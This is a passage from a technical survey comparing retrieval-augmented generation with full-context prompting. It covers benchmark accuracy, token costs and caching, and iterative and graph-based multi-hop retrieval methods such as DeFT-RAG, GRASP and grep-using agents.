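GPT-4o mini couldn't follow a rule to its consequence even when given exactly the right messages, so neither approach helped it on cascade questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash could, and it did far better with the full history than with retrieval, probably because the search seldom returned both the rule and the event that triggered it. Even with the full history, it scored 34 points lower than with the evidence alone, which is roughly the effect of the unrelated text.

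### Why the results disagree

Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that their news experiment isn't a direct comparison, because only the long prompt was sure to contain the evidence.

Most of the other studies use the same documents for both approaches, but full-context prompting still has an advantage in datasets built from Wikipedia. Their creators have already gathered the needed passages and added a limited number of distractors. Li, Cao and colleagues point out that such a text resembles the output of a retrieval step. A full-context prompt made from it therefore benefits from a search that the system didn't have to run.

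Many of these tests compare five retrieved segments with the whole document. When Li, Li and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro more segments on the seven LongBench sets, RAG's average score rose from 37.9 at *k* = 5 to 41.2 at *k* = 10 and 44.1 at *k* = 50, compared with 45.5 for full context. But at *k* = 50, RAG used 95% as many tokens as full context. The remaining gap in scores may reflect the order of the segments, which affected results in tests by Laitenberger and colleagues.

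The results depend on the reader, the model that answers the question. Given the full history on LongMemEval-S, GPT-4.1 mini scored almost three times as high as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, and using DeepSeek V4 Flash as the reader reversed the MEME result. An average over many models, such as LaRA's, depends on how many weak ones it includes. The models in the 2024 and 2025 studies are long out of date, and the two conversation studies used small or inexpensive readers. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

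On MuSiQue, Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer 67 of 200 questions from prior knowledge, without any documents. After Li, Li and colleagues removed those questions, full context's lead over retrieval grew from 13.7 to 16.3 points. Instructing Gemini to use only the supplied text lowered its average full-context score from 50.6 to 45.5, so a study without that instruction partly measures memory.

RAG's accuracy depends partly on the search method. Li, Cao and colleagues tried six search methods on 1,564 questions. Keyword search and two embedding models gave 20% to 22% correct answers, while RAPTOR gave 38.5%. On LongMemEval-S, Zhou and colleagues raised plain RAG's accuracy from 63.2% to 78.0% just by replacing an older embedding model. A comparison that uses a weak search can therefore make RAG look poor, as the 2024 study may have done with Contriever. A second embedding model gave similar results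 in that study, but both models were used for ordinary similarity searches over segments.

Scoring by word overlap can mark a correct answer as mostly wrong. In an example from Li, Zhang and colleagues, the reference answer is only a name, and a full sentence with the right name scored 0.29 out of 1. On one of the two sets about novels, GPT-4o scored 31.5 by the original measure and 82.9 when a language model graded the answers. Since models often answer at different lengths, an overlap score can favor whichever approach produces shorter answers.

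**The wording of the question.** Li, Li and colleagues hid a sentence such as "the passkey is 123456" in a long text and varied the question:

| Question | RAG | Full context |
|---|---|---|
| What is the passkey? | 80.3% | 65.3% |
| What is the special token hidden inside the texts? | 4.6% | 69.3% |
| Which of two passkeys is larger? | 47.6% | 64.2% |

RAG was 15 points ahead on the first question and 65 points behind on the second, although the hidden fact was the same. Its success on the first question came mostly from the word "passkey".

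Many of the test sets in these studies have about 200 questions, so a score near 50% on one of them has a margin of error of about 7 points. Comparing both approaches on the same questions narrows that somewhat, but a lead of 2 or 3 points on one set is still weak evidence that one approach is better. GPT-4o's leads of 20 to 26 points on the multi-hop sets are too large to be chance.

### What each approach costs

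Commercial models charge by the token, with separate prices for input and output. A full-context prompt uses *N* input tokens for each question. RAG has a one-time cost for embedding the collection, then uses only *k* × *s* input tokens per question.

Prompt caching lowers the cost of full context. The provider stores the keys and values computed for the start of a prompt. When a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, the model reuses them, and the provider charges less for those tokens. The documents therefore have to come first, in a fixed order, with the question at the end. The stored values expire after a while, and changing one document invalidates the values for everything after it. Caching saves little with RAG because each question retrieves different segments.

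In *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), a study of long tasks done by AI agents, caching cut costs by 41% to 80% across three providers and cut the wait for the first token by 13% to 31%. Caching everything sometimes made responses slower.

Let *p* be the price of an input token, *r* the price of a cached token as a fraction of *p*, *e* the price of an embedded token and *M* the number of tokens to embed. For *Q* questions that arrive before the cache expires, the input costs are

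$$C_{\text{full}} = pN\,[1 + r(Q-1)],\qquad C_{\text{RAG}} = eM + pksQ$$

Without caching, *r* is 1. The two totals are equal at

$$Q^{*} = \frac{(e/p)\,M-(1-r)N}{rN-ks}$$

When the numerator is negative and the denominator positive, RAG is cheaper from the first question.

The MultiHop-RAG collection, for example, has *N* = 1.2 million tokens, and its 6,296 overlapping segments of 256 tokens total *M* = 1.61 million tokens. With *k* = 10, RAG sends 2,560 tokens per question, about 1/470 of the collection.

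*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) lists prices for GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, of $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens. At those prices, sending the model the whole collection costs 24 cents per question, while sending ten segments costs about 0.05 cents.

Two more prices here are assumptions, and both favor full context. Cached tokens are assumed to cost a tenth of the normal price, which would save more than the study of agents measured. Embedding is assumed to cost as much per token as the language model's input, which is probably too high.

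The table gives total cost in dollars, excluding the cost of the final answers. The last column adds the cost of Anthropic's Contextual Retrieval, with about 75 tokens of context added to each segment. A language model reads the whole article for each segment, so this step would take about 14 million input tokens if all the articles were the same length.

| Questions | Full context | Full context, cached | RAG, *k* = 10 | RAG, *k* = 200 | RAG, *k* = 10, added context |
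|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 3.81 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 3.82 |
| 100 | 24.00 | 2.62 | 0.37 | 1.35 | 3.88 |
| 1,000 | 240.00 | 24.22 | 0.83 | 10.56 | 4.47 |

Plain RAG with *k* = 10 becomes cheaper than full-context prompting at the second question without caching and at the fifth with it. If embedding costs less than about three-quarters of the input price, plain RAG is cheaper from the first question, with or without caching. The index with added context takes 16 questions to recover its cost without caching and about 154 with it.

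A more expensive language model wouldn't delay the point at which plain RAG becomes cheaper than full-context prompting, because it raises the cost of every prompt but not the cost of embedding.

A larger *k* narrows the cost difference. At *k* = 200, which retrieved complete evidence for most of the sampled news questions, RAG costs less than half as much as cached full context over 1,000 questions, compared with a thirtieth at the smaller *k*.

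Output tokens narrow the cost gap further because the model writes them under either approach. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, they cost a quarter of a cent, about five times as much as the ten segments. Uncached full context then costs about 80 times as much per question as RAG, rather than 470 times.

For small collections, caching can make full context permanently cheaper than RAG. Once the cache exists, each question costs as much as *rN* input tokens with full context and *ks* with RAG. With *r* = 0.1 and *ks* = 2,560, full context is cheaper for collections under 25,600 tokens, or about 15,000 to 20,000 words. Retrieving 200 segments raises the threshold to 512,000 tokens. These thresholds apply only while questions keep arriving before the cache expires.

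Longer prompts also take longer to process. With the open-weight reader on LongMemEval-S, Zhou and colleagues measured 8.7 seconds per question for the full history (about 95,700 tokens) and 1.1 seconds for plain RAG (about 1,800 tokens).

### When the collection doesn't fit

The full-context columns in the cost table are hypothetical because the collection is too long for today's strongest models and three times the size of GPT-5.4 nano's 400,000-token window. Self-Route's fallback to full-context prompting fails for the same reason.

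One way to handle a text that exceeds a model's window is to cut the excess, but this can remove the answer. The 2024 study's two sets of questions about novels came from ∞Bench, whose procedure drops the middle of such texts. Li, Zhang and colleagues instead split the novels into parts that fit, asked the question about each part, let the model decline if the part didn't contain the answer, and took a vote among the answers. On the multiple-choice set, this raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 67.7% to 87.9%. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored 76.0% with the middle of the text missing.

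Splitting is less suitable for questions that need several facts. If GPT-6 Astra read the MultiHop-RAG collection in two halves, and each needed article fell into either half at random, one half would contain all the evidence for 50% of two-fact questions, 25% of three-fact questions and 12.5% of four-fact questions. With the test set's mix of questions, that would be about 35% overall.

The model could copy out the relevant facts from each half and combine them in a final prompt. That works for questions that describe every fact they need, as most of the MultiHop-RAG questions do. It can fail when the question leaves out a bridge entity. If the passage about Pulp Fiction is in the first half and the one about Tarantino's birth is in the second, the model may not copy out his birthplace, because nothing in the second half connects him to the film. It would have to find his name in the first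 half before reading the second. If the passages were the other way round, it would have to go back to the first half after reading the second. With a longer chain, it might have to go through the whole collection several times, at 24 cents a pass even with the cheapest of these models.

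## Searching in several steps

A model that finds Tarantino's name in one half of a collection and then reads the other half for his birthplace uses one fact to look for the next. A search system can do the same, usually with far less computation per step because the model reads only a few passages at a time. Researchers call this iterative retrieval, or question decomposition when the system splits the question into explicit sub-questions.

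### The loop

Kang and Li's system, DeFT-RAG, works roughly like this:

1. Search with the original question. If the passages contain everything needed, answer and stop.
2. Otherwise, start an empty list of facts.
3. Give a language model the original question and the list, and have it write one sub-question that asks for the next missing fact.
4. Search with that sub-question, and have the model answer it from the passages.
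5. Add the sub-question and its answer to the list.
6. If the list is enough to answer the original question, answer and stop. Otherwise, go back to step 3.

If six sub-questions don't produce enough facts, the system leaves the loop and answers from a wider search with the original question.

On the earlier MuSiQue question, about where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed his band, a single search was misled by words like "greyhound". The loop might go as follows:

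| Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who performed *Darlings*? | Kevin Drew |
| In which city did Kevin Drew form his band? | Toronto |
| Where do Greyhound buses leave from in Toronto? | Toronto Coach Terminal |

Similarity search handles sub-questions well because each one asks for one fact and names its subject. In the toy example, searching for Tarantino by name raised the second fact's score from 0.36 to 1.00.

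The sub-question also has to make sense by itself, because the embedding model receives nothing else. Kang and Li contrast "Where does the North Sea meet the Atlantic?" with a version that says "that sea", which is clear only to someone who has seen the previous step.

### More complete evidence chains

Kang and Li compared their system with 13 others, all using the same language model and embedding model. The table shows how often some of them retrieved the full evidence chain on MuSiQue. The graph methods, explained below, search a network of entities built in advance.

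| System | Type | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts | Words of passages per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | One search | 46% | 7% | 1% | 870 |
| HippoRAG 2 | Graph | 53% | 8% | 0% | 500 |
| LinearRAG | Graph | 61% | 28% | 19% | 4,110 |
| LogicRAG | Iterative | 59% | 19% | 2% | 750 |
| Hi-Q | Iterative | 72% | 28% | 4% | 920 |
| IRCoT | Iterative | 76% | 37% | 7% | 780 |
| Self-Ask | Iterative | 83% | 41% | 14% | 2,590 |
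| DeFT-RAG | Iterative | 76% | 46% | 18% | 390 |

On three-fact questions, most graph methods found the full chain 6% to 10% of the time, barely more often than plain RAG. LinearRAG did much better but gave the model nearly five times as much text. The four existing iterative methods found the chain for 19% to 41% of these questions, and DeFT-RAG found it for 46% while giving the model the least text of any system.

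Iterative methods also gave better answers. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4o mini and the average costs over the three test sets. Delays are medians.

| System | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Model calls per question | Input tokens | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 41.2 | 65.9 | 79.9 | 1.0 | 1,279 | 2.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 47.8 | 71.3 | 81.3 | 2.0 | 4,250 | 3.9 |
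| IRCoT | 51.0 | 76.7 | 82.3 | 3.0 | 9,775 | 4.6 |
| Self-Ask | 50.0 | 84.9 | 78.3 | 6.3 | 6,140 | 6.8 |
| Hi-Q | 57.7 | 81.2 | 84.0 | 6.6 | 13,928 | 6.4 |
| DeFT-RAG | 62.9 | 85.2 | 87.4 | 4.8 | 1,569 | 9.9 |

DeFT-RAG's lead over plain RAG was 21.7 points on MuSiQue but only 7.5 on HotpotQA, where one search already works fairly well. The results were similar with a newer open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which scored 63.6% on MuSiQue with DeFT-RAG and 39.7% with plain RAG. DeFT-RAG's low token count excludes a second, 4-billion-parameter model that filters passages, decides when to stop, and caused most of the delay.

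### Four kinds of error

Iterative methods still failed on many questions, and Kang and Li trace the failures to the jobs that these methods give the language model. They describe four kinds of error:

- Planning errors happen when a system writes all its sub-questions in advance and gets one wrong. Asked who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme, LogicRAG planned to look up the composer's label and never looked for the guitarist.
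- Dependency errors happen when a system searches for a fact before finding the one it depends on. On the *Darlings* question, LogicRAG searched for the city where "the performer" formed without knowing who that was. It retrieved passages about bands from other cities.
- Rewriting errors happen when a system finds a name but fails to put it into the next sub-question. The search would then still ask where "the performer" formed his band, even though the system had already found Kevin Drew.
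- Tracking errors happen when a system loses a fact it has already found. IRCoT keeps all its passages and reasoning in one growing prompt. It had the whole *Darlings* chain and even wrote that the band was based in Toronto, then answered with the bus terminal in Philadelphia.

DeFT-RAG writes one sub-question at a time, so there is no plan that could be wrong or need rewriting, and it keeps the answers in a short list outside the model's reasoning. It can still write a sub-question that depends on a fact it hasn't found yet. For a question comparing the ages of two films' directors, it searched for the birth date of "the director of Return To Cabin By The Lake" before finding out who that was, and got no answer. It then found both directors and both birth dates, but instead of stopping there, it continued until it ran out of steps and answered with the wrong film. On this type of question,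 38% of such nested sub-questions got no answer, compared with 4% of those about a single relation.

In another case, the system needed the date when Barcelona signed Diego Maradona. It identified Maradona correctly but looked up his date of birth, accepted that as enough and gave it as the answer. A system can find the right bridge entity and still fail if its next sub-question asks for the wrong fact about it.

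### Following links between entities

Graph methods try to find bridge entities without generating new questions. HippoRAG 2 and its predecessor use a language model to extract facts from every passage as triples, such as (Kevin Drew, performed, Darlings). The entities become points in a network, and each triple links two of them. The system starts from the entities in the question and scores the rest with Personalized PageRank, a variant of Google's original method for ranking web pages.

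Personalized PageRank imagines a walker moving through the network. At each step, the walker follows a random link with probability *d* and otherwise jumps back to one of the starting entities. An entity's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

$$\mathbf{s} = (1-d)\,\mathbf{e} + d\,W\mathbf{s}$$

Here **s** is the list of scores, **e** divides a total weight of 1 among the starting entities, and *W* contains the probabilities of moving along each link. The system then ranks passages using these scores.

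A simplified example shows why the walker rarely gets far from its starting point. Suppose *d* is 0.5, every entity has ten outgoing links, no path leads back, and the walker starts at either *Darlings* or Greyhound. Each starting entity scores 0.25. Each further link divides the score by 20, because the walker follows a link only half the time and has ten to choose from.

| Entity | Links from *Darlings* | Score |
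|---|---|---|
| *Darlings* | 0 | 0.25 |
| Kevin Drew | 1 | 0.0125 |
| His band, Broken Social Scene | 2 | 0.0006 |
| Toronto | 3 | 0.00003 |

Kevin Drew scores well enough to turn up in the results, but his band and Toronto don't. The walk also doesn't account for which relation the question asks about, so Drew's other albums score as high as his band does. Greyhound's terminals in Toronto and Philadelphia could both be one link from Greyhound and score about the same, and almost no score reaches Toronto from *Darlings* to raise it above Philadelphia.

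HippoRAG 2 failed in a similar way when Kang and Li ran it on the question. It found Kevin Drew but no passage about his band or Toronto, and it answered from a passage about Greyhound in Philadelphia.

Building the graph also takes a lot of computation. HippoRAG 2 used an average of 18,391 model calls and 10.7 million tokens per collection, and the collections had only about 6,000 to 12,000 passages. MemGraphRAG, another graph method, used 146,555 calls and took nearly 18 hours.

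A graph can still be useful inside a loop. *GRASP* (Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu, 2026) splits each question into sub-questions and answers them one at a time, using a graph that links entities to short factual statements instead of triples. With Gemini 3 Flash, GRASP matched the reference answer exactly on 50.5% of MuSiQue questions. IRCoT combined with HippoRAG 2 scored 47.8% and used twice as many tokens, though it did better than GRASP on HotpotQA, by 67.8% to 63.1%. When GRASP split questions the same way but used HippoRAG's type of graph, its MuSiQue score fell by only 0.9 points, so splitting the question seems to matter more than the type of graph.

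Using the sub-questions written by MuSiQue's makers as a perfect split of each question raised the share of needed passages that GRASP retrieved from 72.9% to 90.4%. Part of that increase came from retrieving five passages for every sub-question instead of five in total. The share for HippoRAG 2, which searched once with the original question, also rose from 70.2% to 81.8% when it could return the same larger number of passages.

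### Ranking passages with the first one in hand

BridgeRAG, the method whose scoring step came up earlier, needs neither a graph nor an open-ended loop. In Bacellar's design, which is for questions that need two passages, it works as follows:

1. Search with the question and treat the top passage as the bridge.
2. Have a language model read the question and the bridge and write three new searches.
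3. Have the model name two key entities from the bridge and the question, and search for each of those too.
4. Combine the results into a pool of up to 20 candidates.
5. Have the model score each candidate for how well it completes the chain, given both the question and the bridge.

The final ranking weights the model's scores at 90% and similarity to the new searches at 10%. The table shows the share of needed passages in the top five. PropRAG searches an index of individual factual statements.

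| Method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | 74.7% | 90.4% | 96.3% |
| PropRAG | 78.3% | 94.1% | 97.4% |
| BridgeRAG, new searches only | 79.4% | 89.1% | not tested |
| BridgeRAG, scored without the bridge | 80.9% | 94.4% | not tested |
| BridgeRAG, complete | 81.5% | 95.3% | 98.75% |

Scoring candidates with the bridge, the idea that gives the method its name, added only 0.5 points on MuSiQue, which could be chance, and 0.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. As noted earlier, the new searches had already drawn on the bridge. (The router described earlier is a cheaper way to use it.)

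The MuSiQue comparison may also favor BridgeRAG. Bacellar took the HippoRAG 2 and PropRAG figures from earlier papers and describes the MuSiQue test questions as needing two facts. But 482 of the 1,000 MuSiQue questions that Jenkins and colleagues took from HippoRAG 2's tests need three or four.

BridgeRAG depends heavily on its first search. Bacellar examined 50 failures by hand and found that the bridge was the wrong passage in 38% of them, and that neither needed passage reached the pool in another 31%. The method took three model calls and about 4 to 5 seconds per question on one graphics processor.

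### Agents that choose their own searches

The methods above follow a fixed procedure. An agent is a language model that instead selects which tool to use next, such as a search or a command that opens a file, and when to stop and answer. It can reword a search that returned nothing or follow up on an unexpected name in the results.

Many agents use keyword search rather than embeddings. The usual tool is grep, a command-line program that finds every line containing a given string or pattern. It suits later steps in a chain because the agent knows the exact name to search for by then.

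In May 2026, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared grep with vector search on 116 LongMemEval questions about past conversations. They tested five models in four agent systems: their own system, Chronos, and the command-line agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. An agent system is the software that prompts the model, runs its searches and returns the results. The researchers put the search results either directly in the model's prompt or in a file that the model had to open. Some of the results, as percentages of correct answers, were:

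| Model and system | Grep, in prompt | Grep, in file | Vector, in prompt | Vector, in file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 93.1 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 76.7 | 68.1 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | 89.7 | 87.1 | 81.9 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 93.1 | 55.2 | 75.9 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 81.9 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 |

Grep scored higher than vector search in all ten combinations of model and system when the results were put in the prompt, but vector search scored higher in five when they were put in a file. Changing the system around Claude Opus 4.6 moved its grep score by more than 16 points, so the search method was only one of several factors that affected the scores.

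Sen and colleagues warn that their questions often depend on exact dates, names and counts, which favors grep, and they don't claim grep is better in general. Chronos also gives the model 15 vector search results before it starts, even in the runs labeled grep. A second experiment, which added a condition with the full conversation history, produced different scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code got 55.2% with grep in one experiment and 81.9% in the other, so differences of a few points in the table mean little.

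*GrepSeek* offers better evidence on multi-hop questions. Salemi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to search 21 million Wikipedia passages with command-line tools. To make training examples, a larger model worked backward from each answer, finding a passage that supported it and then one that led to that passage. The larger model couldn't use the answer itself as a search term. Further training rewarded the Qwen model for correct final answers.

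The table compares GrepSeek with plain RAG and with Search-R1, an agent trained on a conventional search engine. All three use the same Qwen model. For Search-R1 and plain RAG, the table gives the best result from three search methods. Scores measure word overlap with the reference answer, except on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, where they're the percentage of correct answers.

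| Test set | GrepSeek | Search-R1 | Plain RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.3 | 56.6 | 45.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 51.8 | 43.0 | 35.0 |
| MuSiQue | 30.1 | 28.8 | 16.1 |
| Bamboogle | 62.1 | 69.9 | 34.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 34.2 | 26.6 | 9.6 |

Both agents beat plain RAG on every dataset, and their lead was usually larger than the difference made by the choice of search tool. GrepSeek's lead on MuSiQue and its deficit on Bamboogle could be due to chance. GrepSeek took about 8 seconds per question and needed 17 gigabytes of memory for its data. Search-R1, using the larger of two embedding models, took about 6 seconds and needed 221 gigabytes.

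GrepSeek's failures were typical of keyword search. A name with an accent mark didn't match the same name without one, and the tools returned matches in file order, so a passing mention could appear before the most useful passage.

In a study of agents that search raw files, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. It answered 80.0% correctly with command-line tools, at a cost of $1,016, and 69.0% with an embedding search, at a cost of $1,440. But when they doubled the collection from 100,000 documents to 200,000, the command-line agent's accuracy on a 100-question sample dropped by 13.6 points and its tool calls more than doubled. At 400,000 documents it scored 37.5%. Grep returns every match, so a larger collection gives the agent more to sort through.

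### When errors compound

Every additional step is another chance to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *a*, independently of the others, and the answer needs all *n* steps, the chance of getting through the whole chain is

$$P = a^n$$

| Accuracy per step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
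| 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The GRASP results come close to this pattern. Based on combined figures from Jenkins and colleagues, the system correctly answered about 56% of two-fact MuSiQue questions, 50% of three-fact questions and 34% of four-fact questions. If each step were 77% accurate, the expected rates would be 59%, 46% and 35%. GRASP also planned the right number of steps for 89.4% of two-fact questions but only 66.9% of four-fact ones.

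Even so, a chain of uncertain steps can work much better than one search. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, all three steps succeed 34% of the time, while plain RAG found the full chain for 7% of three-fact questions.

A mistake can also do more damage than a missing fact, because later steps build on it. GRASP can't revise an answer after accepting it, so a wrong one misdirects every later search. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a system that looked for NBC when it needed CBS, repeated the same useless search four times and then made up an answer. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic-R* that a passage can be relevant to the current sub-question and still mislead the agent's later reasoning. They train their retriever partly on whether each passage leads to a correct final answer.

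An error in the original question can also affect every step. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) tested this with speech recognition mistakes. On 2WikiMultiHopQA questions read in Nigerian-accented English, these mistakes lowered the score of a multi-step system, IRCoT with HippoRAG 2, by 0.195, to 0.450. Plain RAG fell by 0.137, to 0.331. The multi-step system started from a higher score, so both systems lost about 30% of their original performance.

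Checking and retrying can slow the compounding. Suppose a system notices a share *r* of its failed steps and tries each of those once more, with the same chance of success. Its accuracy per step becomes

$$a' = a + (1-a)\,r\,a$$

With *a* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5, *a′* is 0.88, and the chance of completing three steps rises from 51% to 68%. The formula applies only if the retry differs from the failed attempt. Repeating the same search four times, as in the NBC case, does not improve the chance of success.

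Stronger models make fewer errors per step, but their errors still add up. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer science papers. Each model started from one paper and had to follow citations to the paper or papers that held the answer, within limits on tokens, turns and tool use. The table shows how often five commercial models opened all the needed papers. The last column is the square of the one-paper rate, the rate expected for two independent searches.

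| Model | One paper needed | Two papers needed | Predicted for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.3% | 77.7% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.8% | 75.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.8% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.8% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% |

The one-paper and two-paper questions are different questions, so the close match may be partly luck.

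Some models stopped too early and others searched too long. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex tended to answer as soon as they found something relevant, which accounted for 34% to 44% of their failures on two-paper questions. Gemini 3 Flash often kept reading and hit the token limit in 27.7% of its runs. Models that found the papers also didn't always answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 found them slightly more often than Gemini 3 Pro did, but it answered 77.5% of all questions correctly, compared with 89.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

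*Wikidata Search Traces* (2026) includes a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, which had to find answers in Wikidata's network of facts. Using ordinary tool calls, it correctly answered 40 of 50 questions about a single entity but only 9 of 50 multi-hop questions. When models instead wrote code to query the data, gpt-6-luna correctly answered 19 of the multi-hop questions and the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B answered 28. In that setup, gpt-6-luna reached the target entity on 35 of the 50 questions, so it often found the right entity but still gave the wrong answer. The model is inexpensive, at about a cent per question, and the results for Wikidata's structured facts may not carry over to documents. None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

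### The price of more steps

DeFT-RAG's search loop added only about 300 input tokens per question compared with plain RAG. Its median delay was four times as long, but the small decision model, which ran on a single graphics processor, took up 60% to 70% of the average answering time. When Kang and Li used a faster commercial decision model, the median delay fell from 9.9 seconds to 5.0, and accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points.

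DeFT-RAG also saves work by trying one search first, much as Self-Route does before sending the full text. It can reuse answers to sub-questions from one question to the next. For example, "In which city is the headquarters of Sazerac Company located?" has the same answer whichever whiskey the original question was about. Over 1,000 MuSiQue questions, stored answers covered 23.1% of the sub-questions and cut model calls by 12.9%, with no loss of accuracy.

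Agents built on large models can cost far more. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a search tool and the results of an initial search, then had it search for what was missing. They tested it on business documents and on questions that require reasoning to recognize a relevant text. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent improved on the same embedding model used alone by 4.9 points on the business documents and 12.5 on the reasoning questions, an average of 8.7 points on a standard 0-to-100 measure of search quality.

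On the business documents, the agents averaged 107 seconds and 764,100 input tokens per question, while ordinary search took 0.67 seconds. The token average covers Claude Opus 4.5 and an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which used about the same number. An agent usually resends its whole history with every step, so much of this text was probably repeated, and prompt caching would lower the cost.

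Without caching, 764,100 tokens would cost about 15 cents at GPT-5.4 nano's price, compared with 24 cents for putting the whole MultiHop-RAG collection in one prompt. With a collection of half a million tokens, an agent like this would process more text than full-context prompting. DeFT-RAG's 1,569 tokens are a tiny fraction of either amount. Kang and Li didn't compare the loop with full-context prompting, so their results don't show whether its answers would be as good.
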